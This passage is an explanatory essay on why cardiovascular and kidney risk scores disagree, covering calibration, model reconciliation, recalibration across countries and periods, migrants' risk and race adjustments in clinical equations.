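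Better information should produce some of this spread, since a group's average risk can be right while its members' risks differ. But Pate and colleagues didn't claim that model F was the right one. They took the extra inputs from the medical literature to see how much the predictions would change, and another team could have chosen different ones. The database had no usable information on diet or exercise, so the full range of defensible figures is probably wider than this spread.

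### Why the accuracy statistic barely moved

Harrell's C measures *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who won't. C is the probability that, of two randomly chosen patients, the one with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. From model A to model F, C rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 for women and from 0.84 to 0.85 for men.

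C depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model halves everyone's predicted risk, a man at 12% drops to 6% and no longer qualifies for a statin, but C stays the same because the order hasn't changed. Adding calendar year to a model has almost this effect on patients assessed in the same year.

Most pairs are also easy to rank. Nearly any model will put a 75-year-old above a 30-year-old, and a population aged 25 to 84 contains many such pairs. Pate and colleagues report another statistic, called D, which implies that women's risks under model A typically differ from the middle of the range by a factor of about 4.5. Switching from model A to model F typically changed the estimated risk of a woman in the 9–10% band by a factor of about 1.4. If changes of that size are unrelated to the original risks, they widen the overall spread by only 2 or 3% on a logarithmic scale. A change by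 a factor of 1.4 can therefore determine whether one woman takes a statin while barely affecting how well the model ranks random pairs.

Pate and colleagues also warn that the small gains in performance do not prove that more inputs are better. They attribute the gains to overfitting, which a test on patients from the same database may not expose. With nearly four million patients and a few dozen inputs, the models are more likely to have learned the habits of these particular medical practices than chance patterns. For example, the number of records in a patient's file depends partly on how much her doctor writes down. Patterns that reflect such habits would also hold for the test patients but could fail in another health system.

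### Agreement about low risk, disagreement about high risk

Established scores conflict as well. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* (van Staa, Gulliford and colleagues, 2014) compared those three scores with the researchers' own model in 1.8 million people. When QRISK2 gave a risk below 15%, the other three methods all agreed in 89.8% of cases. When it gave a risk of 20% or more, then the usual threshold for a statin, all three agreed in only 48.6%.

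The researchers also divided people into twenty equal groups by predicted risk. QRISK2 came within two percentage points of their own model for 99.9% of people in the lowest group but for only 13.3% in the highest. This contrast arises partly because two models can hardly differ by two points about people whose risk is close to zero. It still matters because treatment decisions concern the people at higher risk. QRISK2 averaged only 0.4 points above the researchers' model over the whole period, but this average hides two larger gaps: QRISK2 was 3.2 points below for people assessed in 1998–2000 and 2.2 points above for those assessed in 2010–2011. The researchers' own ten-year figures also need some caution, because only about one person in twenty had ten years of follow-up.

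Scores may also differ because they predict different outcomes. In *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice*, Lagerweij, Moons and colleagues (2019) applied four heart scores to 18,137 Dutch adults. They first recalibrated each score, adjusting its average prediction to match the outcomes in that group. The scores discriminated about equally well, with C between 0.78 and 0.81, but the average predicted risk was about 5% with a version of Framingham and under 1% with SCORE, the predecessor of SCORE2. Framingham's outcome included many non-fatal conditions, whereas SCORE counted only deaths. Both scores could be right for the same person, so a decision aid that quotes two scores has to check that they refer to the same outcome before treating them as conflicting.

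### Correcting two models until they agree

When two models do estimate the probability of the same outcome and disagree, data can show that at least one is wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use this fact to argue that the reference class problem gets easier when a model makes predictions about many people. They accept that one person's probability may remain unsettled, but deny that two models can disagree substantially about a large share of a population and both remain equally well justified.

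Their argument starts from *multicalibration*, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A multicalibrated model passes the calibration check in every group on a chosen list, not just in one, and the groups can overlap. In Roth and Tolbert's version, every group *S* on the list must satisfy

|average prediction in *S* − share of *S* with the outcome| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The list might contain smokers, people over 50, people born in Romania, and everyone to whom the model gives a risk of about 20%. If the model fails in one group, its designers shift its predictions there and check again. Each shift reduces the model's average squared error, known as the *Brier score*, so the process has to end.

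Multicalibration alone doesn't produce a unique answer. Two models can pass the check in every listed group and still differ about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert's solution is to use the disagreement itself to define a new group:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models differ by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Separate the people for whom the first model gives the higher figure from those for whom the second does.
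3. Take one of these two sets, provided it is large enough, and count how many of its members had the outcome. The models' average predictions for the set are more than 5 points apart, so at least one of them must be off by more than 2.5 points.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the whole set so that their average matches the outcomes.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of people, such as 5%.

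In an invented example, two models, X and Y, disagree about 5,000 of 100,000 people. X gives all 5,000 a risk of 14%, and Y gives them 6%. Of the 5,000, 400 (8%) had a heart attack or stroke. X was 6 points too high and Y was 2 points too low, so the procedure subtracts 6 points from X's predictions for these people. The models are now 2 points apart, which is within the tolerance.

The correction reduces X's Brier score by the set's share of the population times the square of the shift, here 0.05 × 0.06², or 0.00018. That is small, but the score can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, and the aim is for them to agree within 5 points for 95% of people, with 95% confidence. This takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, leaving out constant factors. The original theorem,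 from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023), includes those factors and gives an upper limit of 25,600 rounds for the same settings.

The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many facts the models use about each person, which is an advantage over looking for people who match on every trait. But it has to be data that neither team used to build its model.

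Roth and colleagues argue that researchers keep finding equally accurate models that disagree because designers usually look for the best model of a fixed type, such as a decision tree of limited size, and several models of that type may tie. The correction produces a better model that may not belong to that type, so the tie lasts only while designers limit themselves to it.

The procedure needs far fewer rounds in practice. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on data about crime, income, credit and similar subjects. It always finished within seven rounds and nearly always left no disagreement. But in these tests, two predictions counted as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 20 percentage points, so SCORE2's two figures for the man in Spain, 5.9% and 14.0%, would already count as agreeing.

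Heart risks need a much finer tolerance, which requires far more data. For agreement within one point for 99% of people, Roth and Tolbert's formula gives about 9.5 million data points, again without constants. That is more than twice the number of patients in Pate and colleagues' study.

Behzad and colleagues also found that when designers reconcile more than two models, the result depends on the order. On one set of income data, the final model's average squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. Designers could compare several orders and keep the most accurate result, but the dependence on order brings back some of the arbitrariness that the procedure was meant to remove.

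### The people left over

Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, a man in the small share of people about whom the corrected models still disagree. He may see no reason to care that the models agree about nearly everyone else, but that agreement leaves few cases like his, so institutions can give each one more attention. They could send his case to a panel of experts or, if one outcome is clearly better for him, use the prediction that favours him.

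The second suggestion works better for a prisoner seeking parole than for a patient. For the man in Spain, neither figure is clearly favourable, because with a low one he avoids a daily tablet and with a high one he gets protection he may need. Experts could help by ordering a scan of his arteries, but if they only looked at the same records, they would face the same gap in the data.

The leftover cases can be numerous in absolute terms. About 29 million people in England were eligible for a QRISK2 assessment in 2016, and 5% of them is nearly 1.5 million. They may also be the people for whom the advice matters. In Pate and colleagues' test data, models A and F put about 3% of women and 4% of men on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. But of the people model A put above the threshold, model F put 13% below it.

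The disagreement could also fall entirely on one minority. Roth and colleagues prove that, after reconciliation, two models' average predictions for a group can differ by at most

ε + α / μ,

where ε is the tolerance, α is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree, and μ is the group's share of the population. With ε and α both at 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share of the population | Largest possible gap between the models' averages |
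|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points |
| 50% | 15 points |
| 20% | 30 points |
| 10% | 55 points |
| 5% | No limit |

Behzad and colleagues offer a separate guarantee, meant for minorities, that if one of the two models is accurate for a group, reconciliation will make the other nearly as accurate for that group. It applies only to groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. That is 59% with ε and α at 0.05, and 97% with the settings in their own experiments, so the guarantee covers no minority in either case. The procedure may well do better than its guarantees, but someone would have to check this for each group.

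A correction that brings two models into agreement can make one of them less accurate for a minority. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 people in the example had moved from Romania to Spain, and that 70 of those 500 (14%) had a heart attack or stroke. The other 4,500 people had 330 events, or about 7%. X's figure of 14% was exactly right for the migrants, but the correction lowers it to 8%, as it does for everyone else. X is now more accurate overall but less accurate for the migrants, and the two models agree on figures for them that are much too low.

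Multicalibration can repair this if the designers put migrants from Romania on the list of groups, because the check would show an observed rate of 14% where the model predicts 8%. But someone has to think of the group, and it has to be large enough to measure. Five hundred people would probably be enough for a gap of this size, but the 25 similar men in the earlier register would not, so the designers would have to use shrinkage again for them.

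Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Nobody could use a record of past weather to tell which world they were in. Two forecasters who both say 50% have nothing left to reconcile, but a better-informed forecaster might still prove them both wrong.

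### Whose outcomes count

A more basic limitation for the man in Spain is in step 3, where someone counts what actually happened. The theorem assumes that both sides accept the same data, or at least the same way of sampling people. Roth and colleagues state this condition and add that if the sample doesn't represent the population, the models may still disagree about many people in that population.

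The two versions of SCORE2 differ by 8 points for men like him. If the outcomes come from Spain, the procedure will lower the figures from the version for very-high-risk countries, and if they come from Romania, it will raise the figures from the version for low-risk countries. A sample from both countries would give figures in between, depending on how many people came from each. In every case the models end up agreeing on figures that are correct for the population that supplied the outcomes. He needed help choosing that population, but the procedure requires someone to choose it beforehand.

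One could instead pool data from many countries and include where each person grew up and where each lives now. The theorem allows any number of such details. This design is better because it estimates from the data how much each country matters. But a man who moved from one country to the other would still belong to a small part of the pooled population, and the guarantees are weakest for small groups.

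Roth and Tolbert still show that designers with two conflicting models and a common population can use the conflict to find errors, so they shouldn't simply pick one model. They also point out, in reply to Buchholz, that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about individuals, which could hardly happen if each had found the right reference class.

### What a calibrated score can tell one person

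All these repairs rely on calibration, and the philosopher Lily Hu argues that calibration has a reference class problem of its own. Her paper *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) is mainly about fairness. Many writers on fairness want scores to be calibrated within groups, such as racial groups, so that a score of 8 out of 10 will "mean the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu replies that this holds only if the groups used to check calibration are the right reference classes for the people being scored.

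Hu's example is Emily, a white woman of 20 with a score of 8, which is meant to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. Among both white people and 20-year-olds with that score, 80% have the outcome, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But only 67.5% of women with a score of 8 have the outcome, and 70% of white women of 20 with that score do, which suggests that 80% is too high for Emily. Calibration by race doesn't establish what the score means for her, because she also belongs to other groups.

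Adding more groups helps, but Hu denies that it can fully solve the problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong can be treated as a group. Hu also sees a dilemma for anyone who claims that calibration determines what a score means for an individual. They can't know that the calibration check used the right class for each person unless they have a way to find that class, and if they do, they can look up its outcome rate directly and don't need the check.

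The claim about every possible group proves less than it seems to, because some groups can be identified only in hindsight, such as "people with a predicted risk of 8% who later had a heart attack." Nobody can know in advance that they belong to that group, so a model's failure there gives them no reason to doubt their predicted risk. Calibration matters only in groups that people can recognise beforehand and that are large enough to measure. This doesn't justify the scores in Hu's example, because Emily's sex was known all along.

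Some defenders of calibration fall back on the claim that scores mean the same on average for women as for men. Hu answers that this is little comfort to a woman whose own score may be wrong. A better reply is that calibration can reveal a faulty score, even though it can't establish what a score means. Hu allows that calibration may still be useful as a diagnostic. The 67.5% for women gives Emily's assessors good reason to distrust the 80%, even if they can't say which class is right for her. They can then look at white women of 20 and move to 70% if there are enough of them. Roth and Tolbert's procedure similarly improves models by finding groups in which they fail.

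On this view, a person has more reason to trust a score that has passed many checks than one that has passed few, but only if the checks covered that person's relevant traits. The man in Spain could reasonably ask whether anyone has compared the score's predictions with outcomes among people who moved there from a very-high-risk country. If nobody has, good calibration among Spanish residents as a whole is little evidence about whether 5.9% is too low for him.

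## Matching a risk score to the place and period of use

A score can rank people well and still overestimate the risk for nearly all of them if the disease was more common where and when researchers collected the data. Building a new score for each country would take years of follow-up on many thousands of people, so researchers usually adapt an existing one through *recalibration*, which keeps the relative effects of the risk factors and replaces the baseline rate.

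### Replacing the baseline rate

In an invented example, researchers develop a score in a town where 8% of non-smokers and 16% of smokers have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors in a second town want to use it. A quarter of the people there smoke, and the local register shows that 5% of the whole population have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Recalibration takes three steps:

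1. Keep the relative effect, which is that smokers have twice the risk of non-smokers.
2. Apply the original score to the second town. The average prediction is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%, which is twice the observed 5%.
3. Halve the baseline, so that non-smokers get 4% and smokers 8%. The average is now 5%.

Real scores combine several risk factors, often in a formula of the form

risk = 1 − *S*ʳ,

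where *S* is the share of people with average risk factors who go ten years without the outcome, and *r* is this person's rate of events relative to that average person. If *S* is 0.95 and *r* is 2, the risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. When Lagerweij and colleagues recalibrated their four scores for Dutch adults, they replaced *S* and measured each risk factor from the Dutch average, separately for men and women.

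The method assumes that relative effects are the same in both places, but smoking might triple the risk in the second town, perhaps because smokers there smoke more.

| | Original score | Recalibrated score | True risk if smoking doubles it | True risk if smoking triples it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 8% | 4% | 4% | 3.3% |
| Smokers | 16% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Whole second town | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

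The recalibrated score matches the town's overall rate in both cases, so finding the error requires counting events among smokers separately. If treatment is worthwhile above 9%, a decision aid using the score would wrongly advise every smoker in town against it. Recalibrating the baseline also leaves people of the same sex in the same order, so it can't correct a poor ranking among them.

Researchers accept this because estimating a local rate takes much less data than estimating the effect of each risk factor. A register of deaths and hospital admissions is enough for the rate, but the effects require detailed records of many people who later fell ill. Recalibration takes the effects from a large population and the overall level from the local one, a compromise that resembles shrinkage.

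### Framingham abroad

The best-known score to need this adjustment came from Framingham, a town in Massachusetts whose residents researchers have followed since 1948. In some European populations, it predicted more cardiovascular disease than occurred. In *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, Ching, Mohamad and colleagues (2026) give this overprediction as the main reason European researchers pooled studies from 12 countries to build SCORE.

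Doctors in Singapore used a version of the Framingham score that researchers had adapted with local data from 1982 and 1995. It predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred in a Singaporean study that ran from 2004 to 2010, and did so for both sexes and every ethnic group. Because researchers had already adapted the score to Singapore, its foreign origin can't easily explain such a large error. A fall in disease rates since the 1980s, like the one Pate and colleagues found in England, is a more likely cause.

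SCORE also became outdated, since its data came from people who joined studies before 1986. It had only two regional versions. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* notes that several countries, including the Netherlands, Greece and Switzerland, recalibrated it to their own disease rates.

### How SCORE2 arrives at 5.9% and 14.0%

SCORE2's developers recalibrated their risk score for the whole of Europe. They estimated the relative effects of risk factors from 677,684 people in 45 studies, then sorted countries into four regions by their rates of death from cardiovascular disease. Because the score also predicts heart attacks and strokes that people survive, they multiplied death rates by the number of events per death at each age to estimate the rate of all events. These multipliers came from registers and studies covering 10.8 million people. Finally, they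 adjusted the score so that its predictions for people with average risk factors matched each region's estimated event rate.

| | Low-risk countries | Very-high-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people, standardised for age and sex | Under 100 | 300 or more |
| Risk of a 50-year-old man with the running example's measurements | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Risk of a woman with the same measurements | 4.2% | 13.7% |
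| Men aged 40–69 with a risk above 10% | 3.4% | 51% |
| Women aged 40–69 with a risk above 10% | 0.1% | 32% |

Changing region multiplies the man's risk by 2.4 and the woman's by 3.3. The multipliers differ because the developers recalibrated separately for each sex. A 10% treatment threshold would select about one in thirty men in the low-risk region and half of men in the very-high-risk region.

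The 14.0% estimate is less certain than the 5.9% estimate. Most of the studies behind the relative effects came from low-risk and moderate-risk countries. The developers also had no suitable data on the ratio of events to deaths in very-high-risk countries, so they used the ratios from the high-risk region, which were lower than those in lower-risk regions. If the ratio is lower still in countries like Romania, 14.0% is too high.

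The developers then tested the score on 1.1 million people in 15 countries, but Romania was not among them. C, which measures how well the score ranks people by risk, was about 0.67 in the Lithuanian and Russian studies and 0.73 in Spain. The lower values could mean the relative effects transfer imperfectly, although a narrower age range in a study also lowers C. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* argues that the effects transfer because relative risks were broadly similar in all regions. The developers compared predicted with observed risk for individual people only in a British database, because the other studies might not reflect current rates. His 14% therefore does not come from counting heart attacks among Romanian men like him.

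A region is also a coarse reference class. In a Portuguese study, SCORE2 overestimated risk among people in its higher risk categories, even though Portugal is assigned the moderate-risk version. SCORE2's design makes this fairly easy to fix, because a country with good registers can replace the regional rate with its own.

### A change of period in the United States

American doctors have recently replaced their standard score with one fitted to newer data. From 2013 they used the *pooled cohort equations*, which researchers built from 24,626 people in long-running studies. In 2023 the American Heart Association released a successor, PREVENT, which also accounts for kidney function and leaves out race. PREVENT's data came from 3,281,919 people in 25 datasets covering 1992 to 2017, according to *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular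 Disease EVENTs*. Ching and colleagues point out that 94% of those people came from a single store of electronic health records.

The new equations give much lower risk estimates than the old ones. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) compared the two sets of equations in American adults in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations*. The average estimated ten-year risk fell from about 8% to just over 4%, as The Hospitalist reported. With the treatment threshold left at 7.5%, the number of adults who would be advised to take a statin under the guidelines fell from 45.4 million to 28.3 million, according to the University of Michigan's *Statins for heart disease prevention could be recommended for far fewer Americans*. Another team estimated in 2024 that using the new equations with the old thresholds for statins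 and blood-pressure drugs would lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

American guidelines have since changed the thresholds as well. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaces the 2018 guideline and adopts PREVENT. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises its rules for people without heart disease. Doctors should recommend treatment to lower cholesterol at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and treatment is reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. Below 3%, a statin is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 if their LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or their *thirty*-year risk is at least 10%.

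In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used survey data on 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79 to separate the effects of these changes. They counted everyone who already takes a statin or would qualify for one.

| Change from the 2018 guideline | Change in number of adults |
|---|---|
| PREVENT with the old 7.5% threshold | −10.4 million |
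| Lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% | +7.4 million |
| Net effect on firm recommendations | −3.0 million |
| Net effect when "reasonable" treatment also counts | +20.8 million |

The last figure comes mainly from the thirty-year rule, because most Americans aged 40 to 59 have a thirty-year risk of at least 10%. Counting heart attacks over a longer period thus expanded treatment more than the newer data reduced it. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a separate analysis that put the increase at nearly 25 million.

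Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) gives the reasons for the lower thresholds. PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than the old equations' estimates, and PREVENT puts about as many adults at a risk of 3% or more as the old equations put at 5% or more. Trials have found that statins do more good than harm in groups with a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. This last reason is the strongest, because keeping the number of patients steady doesn't show that the old number was right.

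A treatment threshold applies only to the risk score it was set for. Someone with a PREVENT risk of 6% qualifies for a firm recommendation for treatment under the 2026 guideline but falls below the old threshold of 7.5%. A chatbot trained on texts from both periods could easily apply the old threshold to the new score and tell this person that they don't need treatment.

Newer data can also be a poor fit for someone deciding whether to start treatment, who wants to know their risk without it. Many people in recent datasets took statins, which prevented some of the events researchers would have counted. Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT* reports a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that PREVENT underestimated risk in patients who did not take statins and that the pooled cohort equations came closer. However, statins can't explain the whole drop in risk. If a statin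 removes a quarter of the risk, a group with an untreated risk of 8% would still have a risk of 6% even if every member took one throughout.

### Two scores for the same Spanish workers

Even in Spain, the man could get a different answer from another doctor. Many Spanish doctors still use REGICOR, a version of the Framingham coronary score recalibrated with data from the Girona area. Sarmiento Cruz, Tárraga López and colleagues applied REGICOR, SCORE2 and several other scores to 216,310 workers aged 40 to 64 in *Clinically Relevant Discordance Between SCORE2 and REGICOR in Spanish Workers* (2026). One uncorrected Framingham score put 29.3% of the workers at a risk of 10% or more, compared with 2.0% for REGICOR. SCORE2 classed 7.2% as high-risk, but they were mostly different people from those REGICOR selected.

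| | High risk with REGICOR | Not high risk with REGICOR |
|---|---|---|
| High risk with SCORE2 | 1,230 | 14,387 |
| Not high risk with SCORE2 | 3,179 | 197,514 |

Both scores classify 91.9% of the workers the same way, but almost entirely because both classify most workers as not high-risk. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is 0.094, only slightly better than chance. Both scores classify 1,230 workers as high-risk, compared with about 320 if the two classifications were unrelated.

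Much of the disagreement could arise without either score being wrong. SCORE2 predicts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, whereas REGICOR mainly covers coronary disease. The study's high-risk threshold for REGICOR is 10% at every age, while the threshold for SCORE2 is 2.5% below the age of 50 and 5% from 50 onwards. A man could correctly be given a 6% risk of the wider set of events and a 4% risk of coronary disease, and count as high-risk only under SCORE2.

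Recalibration doesn't remove this kind of conflict. Lagerweij and colleagues found that 2,618 Dutch adults were above the treatment threshold for their recalibrated Framingham score. Just 32 of these adults were also above the threshold for ATP III, which predicts only heart attacks and coronary deaths.

The Spanish counts may not be reliable, though. Recalibration should barely change how a score ranks people of the same sex, yet REGICOR's correlation with the original Framingham score was only 0.32. The average SCORE2 risk of 1.25% also looks too low. About a third of the workers smoked, and if those smokers had an average risk of 4%, they alone would bring the average for all workers to 1.3%. For comparison, SCORE2 gives 5.9% to the man in the running example and 4.2% to a woman like him, although their blood pressure is higher than these workers' average. Someone should check the calculations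 before a health service relies on the exact numbers.

Sarmiento Cruz and colleagues warn that doctors who keep using REGICOR may miss workers who qualify for treatment under European guidelines. That is true almost by definition, because the guidelines use SCORE2. The researchers acknowledge that they did not follow the workers to see who fell ill, so the study can't show which score predicts better.

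### A man who has moved

SCORE2 uses country of residence, so the standard figure for the man in Spain is 5.9%. For people aged 50 to 69, the 2021 European guidelines advise doctors to consider treatment from 5% and generally recommend it from 10%. Under these guidelines, doctors would consider treatment based on his Spanish figure but generally recommend it based on the Romanian one.

Health records from Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, give some idea of which is closer. In 2019 the region had 136,910 adult residents born in very-high-risk European countries, more than half of them in Romania. The table shows the age-adjusted share of men who received a first recorded diagnosis that year.

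| | Born in Spain | Born in very-high-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Stroke and related disease | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Sum of the two | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The migrants had about 1.7 times the coronary rate of men born in Spain, but only 1.1 times the combined rate. SCORE2's Romanian figure is 2.4 times its Spanish figure of 5.9%. Multiplying the Spanish figure by the two Catalan ratios gives about 6.7% to 9.8%, which is between a tenth and a half of the way to the Romanian figure.

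This estimate is rough. The rates are rounded to a tenth of a point, so the true coronary ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2. Unlike SCORE2, the comparison doesn't adjust for smoking, blood pressure or cholesterol. Some of the "new" diagnoses may be old disease that a Spanish doctor recorded for the first time, which would exaggerate the migrants' risk. On the other hand, migrants may see doctors less often, and healthier people may be more likely to move. Income could also matter, since 88% of the very-high-risk group had low or very low incomes, compared with 60% of locals. The records are still evidence against using 14.0% for him, and some evidence that 5.9% is too low.

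The contrast was larger among women. Of those from very-high-risk countries, 0.3% had a new coronary diagnosis, compared with 0.1% of those born in Spain. An adjustment based on men's records could therefore be much too small for a woman with the same history.

The Catalan records did not include how long people had lived there. There is little evidence that a migrant's risk moves towards that of the new country over time. Osei-Yeboah, Moll van Charante and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiovascular Risk Estimation Based on Country-of-Birth- and Country-of-Residence-Specific Scores*, studied 13,794 people in Amsterdam, including people of Turkish, Moroccan, Ghanaian and Surinamese origin. They cite an earlier analysis of the same project in which neither length of residence nor adoption of Dutch culture affected cardiovascular risk. An assistant would therefore have little basis for lowering the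 man's figure by a fixed amount for each year he has spent in Spain.

Osei-Yeboah and colleagues also calculated migrants' SCORE2 risk with both the Dutch version and the version for their country of origin. The resulting risk categories agreed moderately for people of Turkish origin and not at all for those of Moroccan origin. The researchers suspect that the Dutch version underestimates migrants' risk and the country-of-origin version overestimates it. This fits the Catalan data, but they had no outcome data to test it. The effect of the new country may also depend on how well its health system serves migrants. After a first cardiovascular event, patients from ethnic minorities in the Netherlands had higher mortality than Dutch patients, while migrants in Denmark survived at least as well as Danish-born patients.

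Guidelines offer the man's doctor little help with this. The European guidelines suggest multiplying the risk by a set factor for some ethnic groups, such as 1.3 for people of Indian origin. These factors come from British data, and there isn't one for people from Eastern Europe. SCORE2's developers advise doctors to use clinical judgement for patients from at-risk ethnic or social groups, but don't say how much to adjust the risk estimate.

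The American guideline has a more practical procedure. Doctors first calculate the risk, then consider factors that the score omits, such as a family history of early heart disease. If the decision is still uncertain, they can order a scan that measures calcium in the coronary arteries. Although PREVENT is meant for people in the United States, the same procedure would suit the man in Spain. His assistant could tell him that the Spanish score gives 5.9%, that his risk is probably somewhat higher because he grew up in Romania, and that this is enough to discuss treatment with a doctor. If he and the doctor still can't decide, the scan would be the next step.

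## Race, sex and ancestry as inputs to a risk score

The American historian John Hope Franklin was one of the few black members of the Cosmos Club, a social club in Washington, D.C. One day a white woman there gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin told her that a uniformed attendant could perhaps get it. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, treat the incident as a reference class problem. Most of the attendants were black, so the woman had probably judged Franklin by the black people who worked there, although he wasn't wearing the uniform that all the attendants wore.

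Suppose there were 40 black people in the club, 36 attendants and four members. Someone who knew only that a person there was black would put the probability that they were an attendant at 90%. But nobody without a uniform was an attendant, whether black or white. Race was therefore relevant in Salmon's sense only until someone took clothing into account.

Chang and colleagues concede that the inference might have been statistically reasonable if race had been the only thing she could see. Even then, a 90% chance that he worked there would have been a poor reason to give him orders, because asking takes a second and a wrong guess insults a member in his own club.

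Doctors are often in a harder position than the woman, because they use race to stand in for something they haven't measured. American medicine has recently given up two well-known adjustments of this kind, one for kidney function and one for lung function.

### The kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the millilitres of blood plasma the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. High creatinine suggests a low GFR. In American studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The standard 2009 equation therefore raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%.

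For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dl, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 17.9 if he isn't Black and 20.8 if he is. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20, so with the same blood result, only a man who isn't Black would qualify. The equation that replaced it in 2021 doesn't use race and gives 19.2 either way, so he would qualify whether or not he is Black.

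A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended the new equation. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* gives its reasons, including the diversity of the data behind the equation and the judgement that any harm would not fall disproportionately on one group. Critics of the old equation had argued that race is a social category, that it ignores the diversity among Black people, and that the adjustment delayed their care.

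Whether the Black man with an estimate of 20.8 had been treated unfairly depends partly on his true GFR. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the equations with direct measurements in 4,050 people. The table shows the median error.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
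| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black patients, the 2021 equation is about as far off as the old one, but its error leads to earlier treatment. For everyone else, it is less accurate than the old one. These medians aren't enough to settle the transplant case, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

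The new equation has no race term, but it still depends on the racial mix of the participants whose data the researchers used to fit it, 31.5% of whom were Black. When Inker and colleagues varied that share from 0% to 100%, the error in each group changed, but the gap between the groups did not. Someone therefore still has to choose the racial mix of the equation's reference population.

Switching to race-free estimates of glomerular filtration rate (GFR) had large effects on diagnosis. A GFR below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. According to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, the switch raised the share of Black adults below 60 from 7.1% to 9.9% and lowered it among other adults from 7.5% to 5.9%. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found that in the US military's health system,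 the number of Black adults below 20, the threshold for joining a transplant list, rose by 32.6%, while the number of other adults below it fell by 28.4%.

Black patients gained earlier diagnosis and earlier access to transplants, though some may lose drugs that doctors avoid when GFR is low. Other patients face the opposite risks, such as a late diagnosis or a drug their kidneys can't handle. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients at twelve health systems around Philadelphia moved onto or up the transplant list after the change. Of those, 63 received a kidney during 2023, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Donated kidneys are scarce, so when some patients move up the list, others wait longer.

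Kidney function can be estimated without race by also measuring cystatin C, a blood protein whose level at a given GFR depends much less on race than creatinine's does. Equations that combine the two and leave out race came within 30% of the measured GFR for more than 90% of people in both groups, and the gap between the groups shrank. The task force recommended wider use of the cystatin C test, but many laboratories still rely on creatinine alone.

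### What counts as normal lungs

In a lung-function test, a patient blows into a machine that measures the volume of air. The doctor compares the result with the volume expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* explains that older equations multiplied the expected volume by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. In 2012 researchers replaced these fixed factors with separate equations for each group, but the expected values for African Americans remained 10–15% lower.

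Suppose the expected volume is 4 litres for a white man and 3.52 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and a result below 80% of the expected volume counts as impaired. Suppose also that the newer race-neutral reference, a weighted average of the separate equations, gives 3.75 litres for both.

| | Volume | Share of old expected volume | Share of race-neutral expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
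| Black man | 2.9 litres | 82%, normal | 77%, impaired |
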